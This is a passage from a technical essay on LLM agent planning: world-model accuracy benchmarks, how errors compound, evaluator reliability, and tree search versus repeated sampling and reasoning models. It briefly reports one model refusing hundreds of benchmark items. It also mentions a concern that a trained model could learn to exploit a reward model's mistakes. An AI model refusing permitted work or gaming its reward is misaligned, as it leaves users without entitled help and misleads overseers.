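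The first and last questions are hard to answer from a log alone, because the log covers only the actions the planner chose, partly for their good predicted results. A fair test also needs rejected actions, including some that are expected to fail. If the server is shared, the tester has to run these on a copy.

*Discriminative World Models for Web Agents* (2026) merges recorded web sessions that passed through the same page, which gives 7,730 decision points with the real results of several actions. A judge model reads a prediction of one action's result and two real outcomes, and has to pick the outcome that action caused without seeing the action or the starting page. A prediction can pass with one sentence that names the relevant change, but it fails if it only describes what stayed the same, however long and accurate the description is. In one example, the summary from WebDreamer's predictor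 described the result of a different action.

The test is too lenient for the server, though. A judge could still tell "logs deleted" from "backups moved" if the prediction said 160 GB free, which is badly wrong. A builder should therefore also rerun the evaluator with the observed states in place of the predicted ones and count how often the ranking changes.

Measured accuracy also depends on how strictly the comparison treats wording. Exact matching takes little compute and rarely accepts a wrong prediction, but it rejects correct predictions that are worded differently. Word overlap can give a wrong prediction a high score, because a predicted state can share nearly all its words with the true state and still contain a wrong number. In *PatchWorld* (2026), the overlap between a language model's predictions and the real observations fell only from 0.64 to 0.59 over rollouts of up to five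 steps, which makes the predictions look stable but could hide errors of this kind.

A model can judge the meaning instead, but it makes mistakes too. In the newest benchmark, discussed below, the model judge agreed with a provisional human-style ruling on only 79% of 130 borderline cases. It is safer to have a program compare numbers, names and error types, and to use a model judge only for the remaining prose.

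### Language models as simulators

Wang, Todd and colleagues (2024), in *Can Language Models Serve as Text-Based World Simulators?*, ran the first large test of this kind. They took 31 text games about everyday science and had GPT-4 predict the next state, given the true current state, an action and usually the rules. They separated the direct effect of an action from what the environment then does by itself. Turning on a tap is the direct effect, and the cup in the sink filling with water is the environment's response. The table gives GPT-4's best accuracy under any of the prompts they tried:

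| What GPT-4 predicted | When something changed | When nothing changed |
|---|---|---|
| Direct effect of the action | 77.1% | 90.2% |
| Environment's response | 49.7% | 93.8% |
| Both in one prediction | 59.9% | 73.9% |

Most of the errors involved arithmetic, common sense or scientific knowledge, such as how far a temperature rises. When GPT-4 predicted both stages at once, it also tended to leave out responses that it got right when it predicted them separately. A builder could therefore make two calls, one to predict what the action does and another to predict what happens next. Four of the researchers tried the task on the five games where GPT-4 did worst and averaged 80%, compared with GPT-4's 49%, so people could do the task.

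*What's the Plan?* (Hirsch, Uziel and Anaby-Tavor, 2024) tested whether language models could predict the state after several actions in a row, in five standard planning domains. GPT-4 Turbo described the final state correctly 69% of the time on average, with 90% in a domain about ferrying cars and 16% in one with many types of object. It picked the only possible action out of four 71% of the time, where guessing would give 25%. The models' typical mistakes were putting an object in two places at once, such as a ball both in the robot's hand and in a room, and ignoring an action, so that a door was still locked after the robot had unlocked it. A program can catch the first mistake by checking the state for contradictions, but this check misses the second because the predicted state is consistent, though false.

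These models are long out of date, but the same weaknesses appear in later ones. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *From Word to World*, compared prompted models with a small model that they trained on recorded interactions. The figures are for exact matches on a single step:

| Environment | Best prompted model | Trained Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (household tasks) | 77.0% | 99.9% |
| SciWorld (science experiments) | 73.1% | 98.6% |
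| TextWorld (text adventures) | 49.1% | 70.6% |
| WebShop (online shopping) | 66.1% | 79.1% |
| StableToolBench (tool calls) | 0.0% | 48.9% |

Part of the gap comes from scoring by exact match. Three worked examples raised GPT-5's score on TextWorld from 9% to 44%, and it probably learned the expected phrasing from them as well as the rules. But the near-perfect results in the first two rows show that a small model can learn a closed world with fixed rules. Training took 40,000 recorded sessions per world, which a company will not have for its own server. In a 2026 survey, Li and colleagues call the advantage of trained predictors one of the most consistent findings in the field.

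*EnvSimBench* (Liu, Hui and colleagues, 2026) made the task easier in one respect by including the tool's code in the prompt. The model had to predict both the tool's reply and the changes to the stored data. Seven models, among them GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, got the data right in at least 97% of cases where nothing changed. Predictions were much less accurate when something did change. DeepSeek-V3.2 predicted the data correctly in 22% of cases with one or two changes and 8.5% of cases with three to six.

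In that second group, DeepSeek-V3.2 predicted the tool's reply correctly 76.5% of the time. If a planner checked only the replies, its predictor would seem fairly good, even though the predicted state nearly always contained an error. The figures probably understate how well the models can predict, because one wrong field makes the whole state count as wrong, some tools store values that a model can't work out, such as the clock time, and the models ran without extended reasoning.

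*GlobeBench* (Saban, Bannur and colleagues, 2026) provides the most recent measurements. Its 1,632 items cover code, business software, games, mathematics and science, and dialogue. Each item gives a model the history of a session and a final action, and the correct answer comes from running that action. Unlike in Liu and colleagues' test, the model must first work out the current state from the history. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored highest of the 20 models at 49.6%, compared with 28.1% for Grok 4.6. All 20 models failed on 631 of the items.

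On average, the models succeeded on 43.5% of items where the action changed nothing and 5.1% of items where it also changed something it didn't name. Deleting a customer record that several orders refer to would be an example of the second kind. All 20 models also did worse when the answer depended on an event more than 40 turns back. On items with both difficulties, GPT-6 Astra scored 33.5% and the median score of the other models was 2.2%, so the choice of predictor matters a lot for long tasks.

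The 5.1% comes almost entirely from long artificial sessions that Saban and colleagues built to test memory for hidden details, so it doesn't show how accurate an ordinary prediction is. The researchers work for Patronus AI, which makes its own specialised world model, though that model came 19th. Refusals also count as failures, and they do leave a planner without a prediction. Claude Opus 5.5 solved about 45% of the items it answered, but it refused 675 and so scored 26.4% overall.

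These benchmarks show where to look for errors, in actions with several effects and in effects on things the action doesn't mention. Their figures can't be carried over to other systems.

### How errors compound

If each step is right with probability $p$ and the errors are independent, a prediction of $n$ steps is fully right with probability $p^n$:

| Accuracy per step | 3 steps | 5 steps | 10 steps | 20 steps |
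|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 97% | 95% | 90% | 82% |
| 95% | 86% | 77% | 60% | 36% |
| 90% | 73% | 59% | 35% | 12% |
| 60% | 22% | 8% | 0.6% | 0.004% |

Wang and colleagues used this formula to argue that GPT-4's 59.9% accuracy would fall below 1% after ten steps. This is close to a worst case because it assumes that something changes at every step.

Small errors in measuring single-step accuracy can greatly change the formula's result. If a builder checks 100 predictions and finds 95 right, the 95% confidence interval for the true accuracy runs from about 89% to 98%, so the ten-step figure could be from 31% to 82%. Justifying a deep search requires either many more single-step checks or direct tests of whole rollouts.

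Real errors aren't independent, however. The exact formula is

$$P(\text{all } n \text{ steps right}) = q_1 q_2 \cdots q_n$$

where $q_k$ is the chance that step $k$ is right when every earlier step was. Independence with equal accuracy makes every $q_k$ equal to $p$. In practice $q_k$ may fall with depth, because there are more changes to keep track of and the imagined situations become less like anything in the model's training data. Once a step is wrong, later predictions also start from a false state, so one mistake usually leads to others.

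Hirsch and colleagues found that the models' average success fell by 80% as sequences grew from one action to seven. If each extra action reduced success by the same proportion, that proportion would be about 24%. The models had to give the final state in one answer, so a search that writes out every intermediate state may do better.

Errors also cluster by task. Suppose a predictor is always right on half of its tasks and 90% accurate per step on the other half. Its average accuracy per step is 95%, but it gets ten steps right in (100% + 35%) / 2, or about 67%, of tasks, compared with 60% in the table. On the less accurate half, however, it gets all ten steps right only 35% of the time. The server agent's task would be in that half if its predictor didn't account for open files, because every plan that deleted a log in use would contain the same mistake.

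### When an error is harmless

Many errors make no difference to the plan. If the predictor predicts 290 GB free after moving the backups and the real figure is 280 GB, the plan still meets its target. An error can also disappear, as when the predictor wrongly predicts that a service has stopped and the next action restarts it anyway. An error that lowers every option's score equally doesn't change their ranking. If every score is off by at most $\varepsilon$ and the best option leads by more than $2\varepsilon$, the planner still chooses it.

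*From Word to World* gives some evidence of how much prediction errors affect whether a plan works. Its researchers let agents complete tasks inside a trained predictor, then replayed the same actions in the real environment. They divided the success rate of these replays by the success rate of agents that worked in the real environment from the start. For TextWorld this ratio averaged 0.92, even though the predictor matched only 70.6% of single steps exactly. If errors were independent, a five-step rollout at that accuracy would have an 18% chance of being fully right. Most of the mismatches were evidently in wording or in details that the plan didn't depend on.

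The ratio can also miss failures because it compares averages rather than individual plans. GPT-4o-mini completed every TextWorld task inside the predictor, but only 69% of those action sequences worked when replayed in the real environment. In the shopping environment, the average ratio was 0.67. A builder should therefore also record what share of the plans that succeed in the predictor also work in reality.

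A more accurate predictor doesn't always make a better agent. *Self-Evolving World Models for LLM Agent Planning* (2026) tested a predictor called RAWM, which looks up similar past transitions. RAWM was the most accurate of the existing methods in the comparison, but adding it to a plain ReAct agent lowered the agent's success rate in all four settings, in one case from 65.6% to 57.8%. The paper's own predictor, which was more accurate than RAWM, raised the success rate in three settings and lowered it in the fourth.

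### Agents with a perfect simulator

In the January 2026 study by Qian and colleagues, the simulator for games and robot tasks was an exact copy of the environment, so its predictions had no errors. At each step, the agent chose an action and whether to carry it out for real or try it in the copy. The result went into the agent's history either way. The researchers compared this with a version in which the agent didn't know about the simulator, and with one in which it was instructed to simulate before acting.

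The four tasks were crossing a frozen lake, navigating a room, moving objects with a robot arm, and the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. The table shows how often each model used the simulator at least once, and its average success:

| Model | Used the simulator | Success without it | Success with it available |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 27% | 27% | 22% |
| GPT-4o | 18% | 40% | 36% |
| GPT-5-mini | 61% | 41% | 43% |
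| GPT-5 | 21% | 47% | 48% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 99.6% | 35% | 27% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 66% | 42% | 38% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 7% | 20% | 20% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 53% | 40% | 34% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 22% | 37% | 33% |

The usage rates below 1% that people quote from this study come from a separate set of questions about images. For those questions, the simulator was a video generator whose predictions could be wrong, and access to it hardly affected the scores.

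The gains for the two GPT-5 models are too small to mean much. The usage rates imply 684 tasks per model, so one percentage point is about seven tasks. GPT-5 improved from 77% to 89% on the frozen lake, but that is about eight more games out of 64. The loss for Llama 4 Maverick, which used the simulator almost every time, is harder to attribute to chance.

Some agents asked for unhelpful simulations, misread the results, or didn't simulate when it would have helped. Others got a useful result but then got stuck in loops or kept making new plans. Qian and colleagues labelled these failures with help from GPT-4o. The agents also tended to simulate a single guess to confirm it instead of comparing several options.

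Agents that made more simulator calls succeeded less often. The researchers take this as a sign of confusion, but harder tasks would also lead to more calls and more failures. When the instructions required simulation, average success fell on all four tasks. Part of this drop may be due to the step limit. In the published procedure, simulated and real steps count towards the same limit, so an agent that tests every move has fewer moves left to finish the task. If the experiments followed that procedure, the results understate what simulation could do if simulated steps had a separate limit.

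Even so, accurate forecasts weren't enough for these models to make good decisions. A search controller that requests and compares the predictions makes some of the decisions itself, but it still relies on the model to suggest actions and usually to interpret the results.

### Acting, observing and planning again

The usual remedy for compounding error, which WebDreamer uses, is to carry out only the first action of the best plan, observe the result and plan again. Each plan may still cover several steps.

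If each prediction is 95% accurate, a ten-step plan has a 40% chance of containing an error when the agent follows it without checking the results. An agent that observes after each step will make an average of 0.5 wrong predictions over ten steps, but each may only add a few extra steps.

In *From Word to World*'s shopping tests, the predictor couldn't forecast what a search of the shop would return, and the ratio of replayed to real success for GPT-4o's plans was only 0.56. Starting the rollouts from real search results raised the ratio to nearly 1.

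*How Language Models Extrapolate Outside the Training Data* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2024) trained a model to find paths through grids of up to 10 × 10 squares and tested it on grids of up to 20 × 20. With ordinary training, the model failed on the larger grids when it had to write the whole path at once. When it received an observation after every move, it solved some of them, mostly those that were still narrow in one direction. The observations also listed which moves were open, so the benefit didn't come from replanning alone.

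Replanning requires a new search for every real action, and it only helps if the agent can recover from the action it has just taken. If the first action deletes the only copy of a file, the agent observes the result too late to undo it. *From Word to World* tested a safeguard in the online shop, where checking out ends the task. The agent simulated the result before checking out and kept shopping if the predictor predicted failure. With at most two such checks, all seven agents improved by 1 to 16 percentage points. More checks didn't always help. GPT-4 Turbo rose from 18% to 33% with up to two checks but reached only 26% with up to 50, perhaps because the repeated checks filled its context and changed how it behaved.

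Such a check is only as accurate as the predictor, which in this case was trained on 70,000 shopping sessions. On the server, the agent should gather information before it takes the irreversible step. A command that lists open files would reveal the problem with the logs without changing anything, and the agent could move files to the second disk before deleting them. The planner should give extra credit to actions like these because they let the agent use what it observes to decide what to do next.

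Harms that appear late are harder to deal with. Suppose the agent compresses the archives and checks the disk. It finds 220 GB free and no errors, as predicted, and reports success. The report job fails that night. Replanning after every step can't help, because everything the agent observed matched its predictions.

In business software, many effects are delayed or hidden. *World of Workflows* (2026) tests agents in a copy of a corporate system with more than 4,000 business rules and 55 automatic workflows. Changing one record can trigger changes in others that the agent never sees. The frontier models tested consistently failed to predict these side effects, and they broke constraints without any visible sign.

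A builder can have the predictor list the scheduled jobs and other users that depend on whatever an action affects, and have the controller check again after they have run. Until then, the agent should keep the uncompressed archives on the second disk if there is room. The controller should also log the later observation. Otherwise, the prediction that compression would cause no trouble will be recorded as correct.

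## Scoring the branches and deciding how much search is worth its cost

A wrong prediction does little harm if the evaluator catches it, but the evaluator may miss it when the same language model proposes the actions, predicts their results and scores the branches. On the shared server, for example, the model might propose deleting the old logs, predict that 160 GB will then be free, and give the branch a high score. The three calls seem to confirm each other, but they all rely on the false assumption that deleting a file always frees its space.

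If the predictor is wrong in 10% of cases and the evaluator independently overlooks 20% of wrong predictions, an error gets through in 2% of cases. The figure rises to 10% if the evaluator overlooks every mistake the predictor makes. To find out where a system falls between these, a builder can take wrong predictions from the controller's log and count how many the evaluator scored highly. Testing on errors that an engineer made up would probably make the evaluator look too good, because the model may not make those errors itself.

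### GPT-4 checking its own answers

The main argument for self-evaluation is that checking an answer is often easier than finding one. In *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024) doubted that this applies to language models, which they suspect work more by approximate retrieval than by reasoning. They had GPT-4 answer a problem and then check the answer under a separate prompt. If the check failed, they added the criticism to the prompt for the next attempt, for up to 15 rounds.

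The experiments used 100 problems from each of four tasks: the Game of 24, Blocksworld, graph colouring (where no two connected points may share a colour), and Mystery Blocksworld (which disguises the names of the blocks' properties and actions). The table also shows results with a program that always checks answers correctly. In one version GPT-4 received only the program's verdict of right or wrong on each answer, and in the other it received the original prompt again each time.

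| Task | One answer | GPT-4 checks itself | Program checks, GPT-4 gets feedback | Program checks 15 separate answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5% | 3% | 36% | 28% |
| Graph colouring | 16% | 2% | 38% | 40% |
| Blocksworld | 40% | 55% | 60% | 68% |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 4% | 0% | 10% | 9% |

Self-checking made results worse in three tasks but clearly helped in Blocksworld. Most of the gain from the program came from its correct verdicts, since GPT-4 did about as well without any feedback.

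Stechly and colleagues also measured GPT-4's mistakes as a checker:

| Task | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 10.4% | 20.7% |
| Graph colouring | 6.5% | 95.8% |
| Blocksworld | 18.6% | 15.5% |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 0.5% | 97.1% |

GPT-4's verdicts on graph colouring were 72% accurate, whereas rejecting every answer would have been 76% accurate. Its criticisms often referred to connections that weren't in the graph. For Blocksworld, the paper reports an accuracy of 71.8%, but its error counts imply 82.4%, so one of these figures must be wrong.

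These results don't carry over directly to tree search. When GPT-4 rejected a correct answer in Stechly and colleagues' loop, it replaced that answer, often with a worse one. A tree search can keep a low-scoring branch and return to it, so an evaluator that scores every branch too low does less harm.

Wrongly accepted answers are a bigger problem for a search, especially one that generates many poor candidates. With the evaluator's error rates on the Game of 24, 88% of accepted answers are right if half the candidates are right, but only 29% are if one candidate in 20 is right. The share falls because the evaluator judges many more wrong answers at the same error rates.

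### Why the best-looking branch disappoints

Choosing the highest score also favours branches that the evaluator has overestimated. Suppose every branch is really worth 0.5, and each score has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 0.1. The expected score of the best-looking branch among $n$ is

$$0.5 + 0.1\,e_n$$

where $e_n$ is the expected largest of $n$ draws from a standard normal distribution. This is about 1.54 for 10 draws and 2.51 for 100, so the winner scores 0.65 or 0.75 on average. It is still worth only 0.5.

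This wastes computation but doesn't make the choice worse. If the branches really differ, searching more can still help. Let their real values have a mean of $\mu$ and a standard deviation of $\tau$, and let the scoring errors have a standard deviation of $\sigma$. If both are normally distributed, the expected real value of a branch with score $x$ is

$$\mu + \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+\sigma^2}(x-\mu)$$

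With $\mu = 0.5$ and a standard deviation of 0.1 for both the branches' true values and the scoring errors, the highest-scoring of 100 branches scores about 0.85 but has a true value of about 0.68, so about half of its apparent advantage over the average branch is real.

More search does harm when a few bad branches get very high scores. Suppose the evaluator correctly scores 98% of branches, whose values have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.1. The other 2% depend on a false assumption, such as the one about deleted files, and score 0.95 but are worth 0.1. The table compares this with the first example, where all branches were equally good.

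| Branches scored | Equal branches: top score | Equal branches: real value | A few false assumptions: top score | A few false assumptions: real value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| 5 | 0.62 | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.57 |
| 10 | 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.55 |
| 100 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.92 | 0.19 |

In the last two columns, a search over five branches does better than choosing at random, but a search over 100 does much worse, because it will probably find at least one bad branch. The score rises throughout, so someone who watches only the scores would think the search was improving.

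RAP gives each action the value of the best path below it, which can worsen overestimation because this rule selects overestimates at every level. *When LLM Meets Tree Search* recommends the rule for tasks such as code generation, where a test gives a clear pass or fail, but recommends averaging when scores vary a lot.

A builder can remove the effect of random scoring errors by scoring the few best branches again and ignoring their old scores. In the example with equal branches, the winner's new score would average 0.5. Rescoring doesn't help with the false assumption about deleted files, since the evaluator would repeat it.

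### When a larger budget favours plain sampling

Yu, Li and Wang (2025), in *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, compared beam search with repeated sampling as the budget grew. They tested two 7-billion-parameter models, Mistral and DeepSeekMath, on GSM8K and MATH. The beam search kept $b$ partial solutions at each step and generated eight candidates for each. In repeated sampling, the model wrote $b$ complete solutions independently, without any scoring along the way.

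The search used one of two trained evaluators. An outcome model estimates whether a partial solution will lead to a right answer, while a process model judges whether each step is correct. Yu and colleagues measured coverage, the share of problems for which at least one finished solution was right. For DeepSeekMath on MATH, the search's lead over repeated sampling in percentage points was:

| Evaluator | Finished solutions | Level 1 (easiest) | Level 3 | Level 5 (hardest) | Level 5, trained only on easier levels |
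|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome model | 1 | +11.6 | +21.3 | +7.0 | +1.2 |
| Outcome model | 32 | −3.1 | −15.6 | −23.9 | −32.8 |
| Process model | 1 | +8.5 | +12.1 | +2.5 | +5.0 |
| Process model | 32 | −11.6 | −42.5 | −37.8 | −39.1 |

With one finished solution, the search outperformed repeated sampling at every difficulty level, but with 32 it was behind at every level and generally fell further behind on harder problems. The search solved more problems as the beam grew, but repeated sampling improved faster. When Yu and colleagues kept the beam at eight and generated more candidates to choose from, the search did no better and sometimes did worse.

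To find the reason, they completed partial solutions many times to see which ones could still lead to the right answer. In 77% to 89% of failed searches with the outcome model, the beam had contained at least one such partial solution at some step, but the evaluator had dropped them all. Repeated sampling can't fail this way because it drops nothing before the end.

The comparison held the number of finished solutions equal, but not the amount of computation. The beam search wrote about eight candidate steps for each one it kept, so with equal computation its early lead would probably shrink or disappear. On the other hand, coverage counts a problem as solved if any one of 32 solutions is right. That suits a task where a program can identify the right solution, but the server agent has to pick one plan. If it samples 100 whole plans and takes the one with the highest score, that score can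 be an overestimate, just as it can when the agent scores branches.

Yu and colleagues tried two ways of relying less on the evaluator. In one, they picked the surviving candidates at random, favoring those with higher scores. The share of selection steps that kept a workable solution rose by 1.6 to 11.8 percentage points, with the largest gains on problems unlike the training data. In the other, they completed each partial solution once and scored the result, which raised that share by up to 6 points. They measured these gains at single selection steps and didn't report how many more problems the search solved.

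A builder could use the same idea by reserving one or two places in the beam for randomly chosen branches. This lets some low-scoring branches survive, though the final choice still depends on the evaluator.

### How accurate the evaluator has to be

A planner that writes several complete plans and ranks them uses the evaluator once per plan. A tree search uses it at every level, so there are more points where an error can eliminate the right branch. With a beam of one and five choices in a row, the right branch survives 59% of the time if each choice is 90% reliable, and 33% of the time if each is 80% reliable.

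Chen, White and colleagues (2024), in *When is Tree Search Useful for LLM Planning?*, tested how much accuracy a tree search needs. CodeLlama-13B, an open model for programming, wrote database queries for questions from two collections, Spider and Bird, and Python programs for GSM8K. They compared three methods:

- Re-ranking writes several complete programs and returns the one with the highest score.
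- Iterative correction revises a complete program for up to ten rounds.
- Tree search builds a program one step at a time. It completes each partial program, scores the result, and continues from the partial program with the best score.

The first experiment simulated evaluators of different accuracy by randomly reversing the correct score in a fixed share of cases. Tree search did worse than both other methods when the simulated accuracy was 80% or less, but at 90% it improved sharply and began to overtake them.

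The real evaluators were mostly below that. Given one right and one wrong program, CodeLlama-13B scored the right one higher in 58% of pairs on Spider and 49% on Bird, compared with 50% for guessing. GPT-4 Turbo reached about 76% on both, and 94% on GSM8K. Chen and colleagues examined 50 of CodeLlama's mistakes on Bird and found that in half of them it had scored a query that wouldn't run above the correct one. Adding the results of running the queries raised its accuracy on Bird to 80%.

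The next table shows how many Spider questions the methods answered correctly. A single greedy answer scored 62.3%.

| Evaluator | Re-ranking | Iterative correction | Tree search |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-13B | 57.5% | 51.7% | 55.5% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 58.3% | 52.7% | 56.2% |
| CodeLlama-13B, trained to judge and shown execution results | 70.3% | 68.0% | 67.5% |
| Perfect evaluator | 71.0% | 76.0% | 76.2% |

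With either of the untrained evaluators, all three methods did worse than a single greedy answer. Even with a perfect evaluator, tree search gained only about five points over re-ranking. On Bird, with CodeLlama as the evaluator, tree search was also much slower, averaging 296 seconds per question, compared with 76 for iterative correction and 17 for re-ranking. Re-ranking used five programs, so it could have generated and ranked about 85 in the time one tree search took.

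The 90% figure is a useful warning, but it won't be exact for other tasks. The simulated errors were random, while a real evaluator makes the same kind of mistake repeatedly, and the models date from 2023. Scoring also wasn't the only cause of failure in Chen and colleagues' experiments. When re-ranking succeeded and tree search failed, scoring caused 50% to 67% of the failures, and in the rest the search stopped before it found a correct program.

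A builder can test the evaluator on pairs of actions from the same state, where one action is known to have turned out better. If the evaluator picks the better action in 90 of 100 pairs, the 95% confidence interval for its accuracy runs from about 83% to 94%, so a builder needs several hundred pairs to tell an adequate evaluator from an inadequate one.

### Training, mixing and voting

One response to these problems is to train the evaluator. Mendes and Ritter (2025), in *Language Models can Self-Improve at State-Value Estimation for Better Search*, did this for an online shop without telling the model which purchases were correct. During a search, the controller tried several actions from each state and scored the pages they led to. Mendes and Ritter then trained Llama 3.1 8B to write the best next action, the page it led to, the reason for that page's score, and then a value for the original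 state. After training on about 1,500 examples from 50 tasks, the evaluator could predict the next step before scoring a state.

They tested it on 500 new tasks with a simple search that took the best-scoring action at each step. A task counted as solved if any of three attempts succeeded.

| Evaluator | GPT-3.5 Turbo proposing | GPT-4o proposing |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, untrained | 26.4% | 25.8% |
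| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 35.6% | 38.8% |
| GPT-4o | 40.6% | 40.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained | 36.6% | 40.6% |

Training raised the small evaluator's results by 10 to 15 points, to about the level of GPT-4o when GPT-4o did the proposing. Changing the evaluator made a difference of up to 15 points, compared with at most 4 for changing the proposer. Yao and colleagues found the reverse in the Game of 24, where good proposals mattered more. A shop page has a limited set of links and buttons, so a weak model can suggest the right one, and the hard part is recognising it.

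Mendes and Ritter also claim that their method does 20% better than an earlier tree search, LATS, at one thirty-seventh of the cost. The 20% is a relative gain and seems to come from a test of 50 tasks, of which their method solved 23 and LATS solved 19. LATS used Monte Carlo tree search, so part of the saving comes from searching less. The smaller search, with its better evaluator, still did at least as well as the larger one.

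Another response is to divide the work among several models. *SYMPHONY* (Zhu, Tang and Yue, 2026) argues that repeated calls to one model produce very similar branches. Its system has three models take turns proposing and evaluating branches within one tree, and calls a model more often if its branches have scored well. The paper reports better results than earlier methods in question answering, online shopping and programming.

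Their system also reduces a score when the evaluator is unsure. The evaluator gives a value $Z$ and a confidence $C$, and the controller uses

$$R = Z\,(1-E), \qquad E = -C\ln C-(1-C)\ln(1-C)$$

The formula multiplies the value by 0.31 at a confidence of 0.5 and by 0.67 at 0.9. But it also multiplies the value by 0.67 at a confidence of 0.1, so an evaluator that reports very low confidence has as much influence as one that reports high confidence. The formula also does little to counter a false assumption that the evaluator states with confidence.

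Using a different model doesn't help if it is a worse judge. In Mendes and Ritter's table, GPT-4o did slightly better at judging its own proposals than GPT-3.5 did. The agent could see real shop pages, though, so shared mistakes about what an action would do were less likely. Two models may also share a mistake because they learned from similar text. A builder should therefore choose the second model for how often it catches the first one's errors, which the builder can check using the log of wrong predictions.

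Voting has a similar limit. If each score has an error with standard deviation $\sigma$ and any two errors have a correlation of $\rho$, the average of $m$ scores has an error of

$$\sigma\sqrt{\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{m}}$$

With $\sigma = 0.1$ and $\rho = 0.5$, three votes reduce the error to 0.082, and no number of votes can bring it below 0.071. Voting on the answer itself helped GPT-4 only slightly in Stechly and colleagues' tests. The most common of 15 answers was correct for 6% of Game of 24 problems and 42% of Blocksworld problems, compared with 5% and 40% for a single answer.

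### Comparing a tree with repeated sampling

A fair comparison between methods has to count all the computation, including the evaluator's. *When LLM Meets Tree Search* proposes a standard estimate:

$$C_{\text{total}} \approx 2P_{\text{policy}}T_{\text{policy}} + 2P_{\text{eval}}T_{\text{eval}} + C_{\text{verify}}$$

$P$ is the number of parameters in a model, $T$ is the number of tokens it processes, and $C_{\text{verify}}$ is the computation used for outside checks such as running a program. Suppose a model with 70 billion parameters processes 100,000 tokens for proposals and predictions, and an evaluator with 8 billion parameters processes 300,000. The evaluator accounts for only about a quarter of the models' computation. The survey found that using 20% to 30% of the computation for evaluation generally works well.

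The same survey reports that Monte Carlo tree search often gains 10% to 40% over a single greedy answer in mathematics and programming, where a program can check the result. A greedy answer uses far less computation, so these gains don't show that tree search is better than repeated sampling with equal computation. For open-ended writing, the survey found that search usually adds little.

Repeated sampling is easy to run in parallel and needs no scores for partial plans, but some problems are so hard for the model that further attempts almost always fail. GPT-4 solved 5% of Stechly and colleagues' Game of 24 problems with one attempt at each. If every attempt at every problem had an independent 5% chance of success, 25 attempts would solve 72% of the problems, but they solved 42%. In graph colouring, the same calculation gives 99%, but the actual figure was 44%.

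A tree can help with these problems if it stops the model from repeating the same bad start. That probably explains why Yao and colleagues' tree search beat the best of 100 chains in the Game of 24. A builder can therefore start with sampling and use a tree only for the problems that sampling doesn't solve. *Language Models For Generalised PDDL Planning* found a similar pattern in planning programs written by language models. Those that chose each action directly were faster on simple problems, while those that guided a search solved more complex ones.

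### Reasoning models as the alternative

Tree search can be replaced with a reasoning model, which explores options within a single chain of thought. The Chinese AI company DeepSeek took this approach with its R1 model after trying tree search and abandoning it.

*Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) describes DeepSeek's failed attempts. DeepSeek tried Monte Carlo tree search over tokens, guided by a model that estimated the value of partial answers. This value model was hard to train, so DeepSeek couldn't use the search to improve the main model over repeated rounds. DeepSeek also dropped process reward models because its researchers found it hard to define a single step in general reasoning or to judge whether it was correct, and they expected the main model to learn to exploit the reward model's mistakes.

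*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company's own paper, gives a reason why partial answers are especially hard to score in reasoning models, which is that the model may later revise or contradict what it has written. For example, an evaluator that accounts for open files might give a low score to a chain that begins by deleting the logs, even though the model would have corrected the problem two sentences later. A bad start is therefore weaker evidence of a bad result than it was for GPT-4 in the Game of 24.

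DeepSeek instead trained R1 on reasoning tasks mainly by rewarding final answers that a program could check, and R1 performed about as well as OpenAI's o1. DeepSeek's experience is a good reason not to search over individual tokens. It is a weaker reason not to use search in a planner that compares four actions on a server, because that planner has far fewer branches and doesn't use the search to train a model.

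Others have since made tree search work in training. *DeepSearch* (2025) used it to find better solutions for a model with 1.5 billion parameters to learn from. The model averaged 62.95% on mathematics tests, which the paper calls the best result for a model of that size. Training took 5.7 times fewer GPU hours (hours of work by AI chips). A program can check answers in mathematics, so this doesn't solve how to score open-ended plans.

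Early reasoning models didn't always explore well. *Large Language Models Think Too Fast To Explore Effectively* (2025) found that R1 came close to human performance in a task that involved combining elements, and that it repeated old combinations less often than ordinary models did. But its new combinations failed more often than those of people or o1.

Later models are much stronger planners. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025, updated 2026) tested models on 360 formal planning problems from eight domains. Each model had to write a whole plan without tools, and a program checked it. The paper also tested versions of the problems in which random strings replaced all the meaningful names. The classical planners used for comparison had 30 minutes per problem.

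| Planner | Problems solved | Solved with names replaced |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu (classical) | 234 | 234 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| LAMA (classical) | 204 | 204 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |

Some of the models' plans had more than 200 steps. If a model had a 1% chance of an error at each step and never corrected one, only 13% of its 200-step plans would be valid. The best models must therefore make errors less often than that on some problems, or be good at finding their own mistakes.

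Some of their success came from using a method that requires no search. In Blocksworld, Gemini 3.1 Pro often put every block on the table and then built the required stacks, which always works but can take extra moves. It did worse than the best classical planner, Scorpion Maidu, in domains where a simple method is harder to find. It solved 15 Sokoban problems, compared with 22 for Scorpion Maidu, and 16 problems in Rovers, a planetary exploration domain, compared with 31.

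These results make it hard to justify an external tree solely by arguing that language models can't plan, though that argument was reasonable in 2023. But Corrêa and colleagues didn't run a tree search with the same models, so we can't tell from their study whether one would have solved more tasks. The models also had complete rules for every action, which the server agent doesn't have. They used far more computing power than the classical planners, which often needed only seconds on one processor core.

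### Where an external tree still pays

For most new projects, a reasoning model with tools is now the sensible starting point. It can inspect the server, detect that a log is open and change its plan without anyone writing a search controller. If a program can check complete answers, repeated sampling is the next thing to try.

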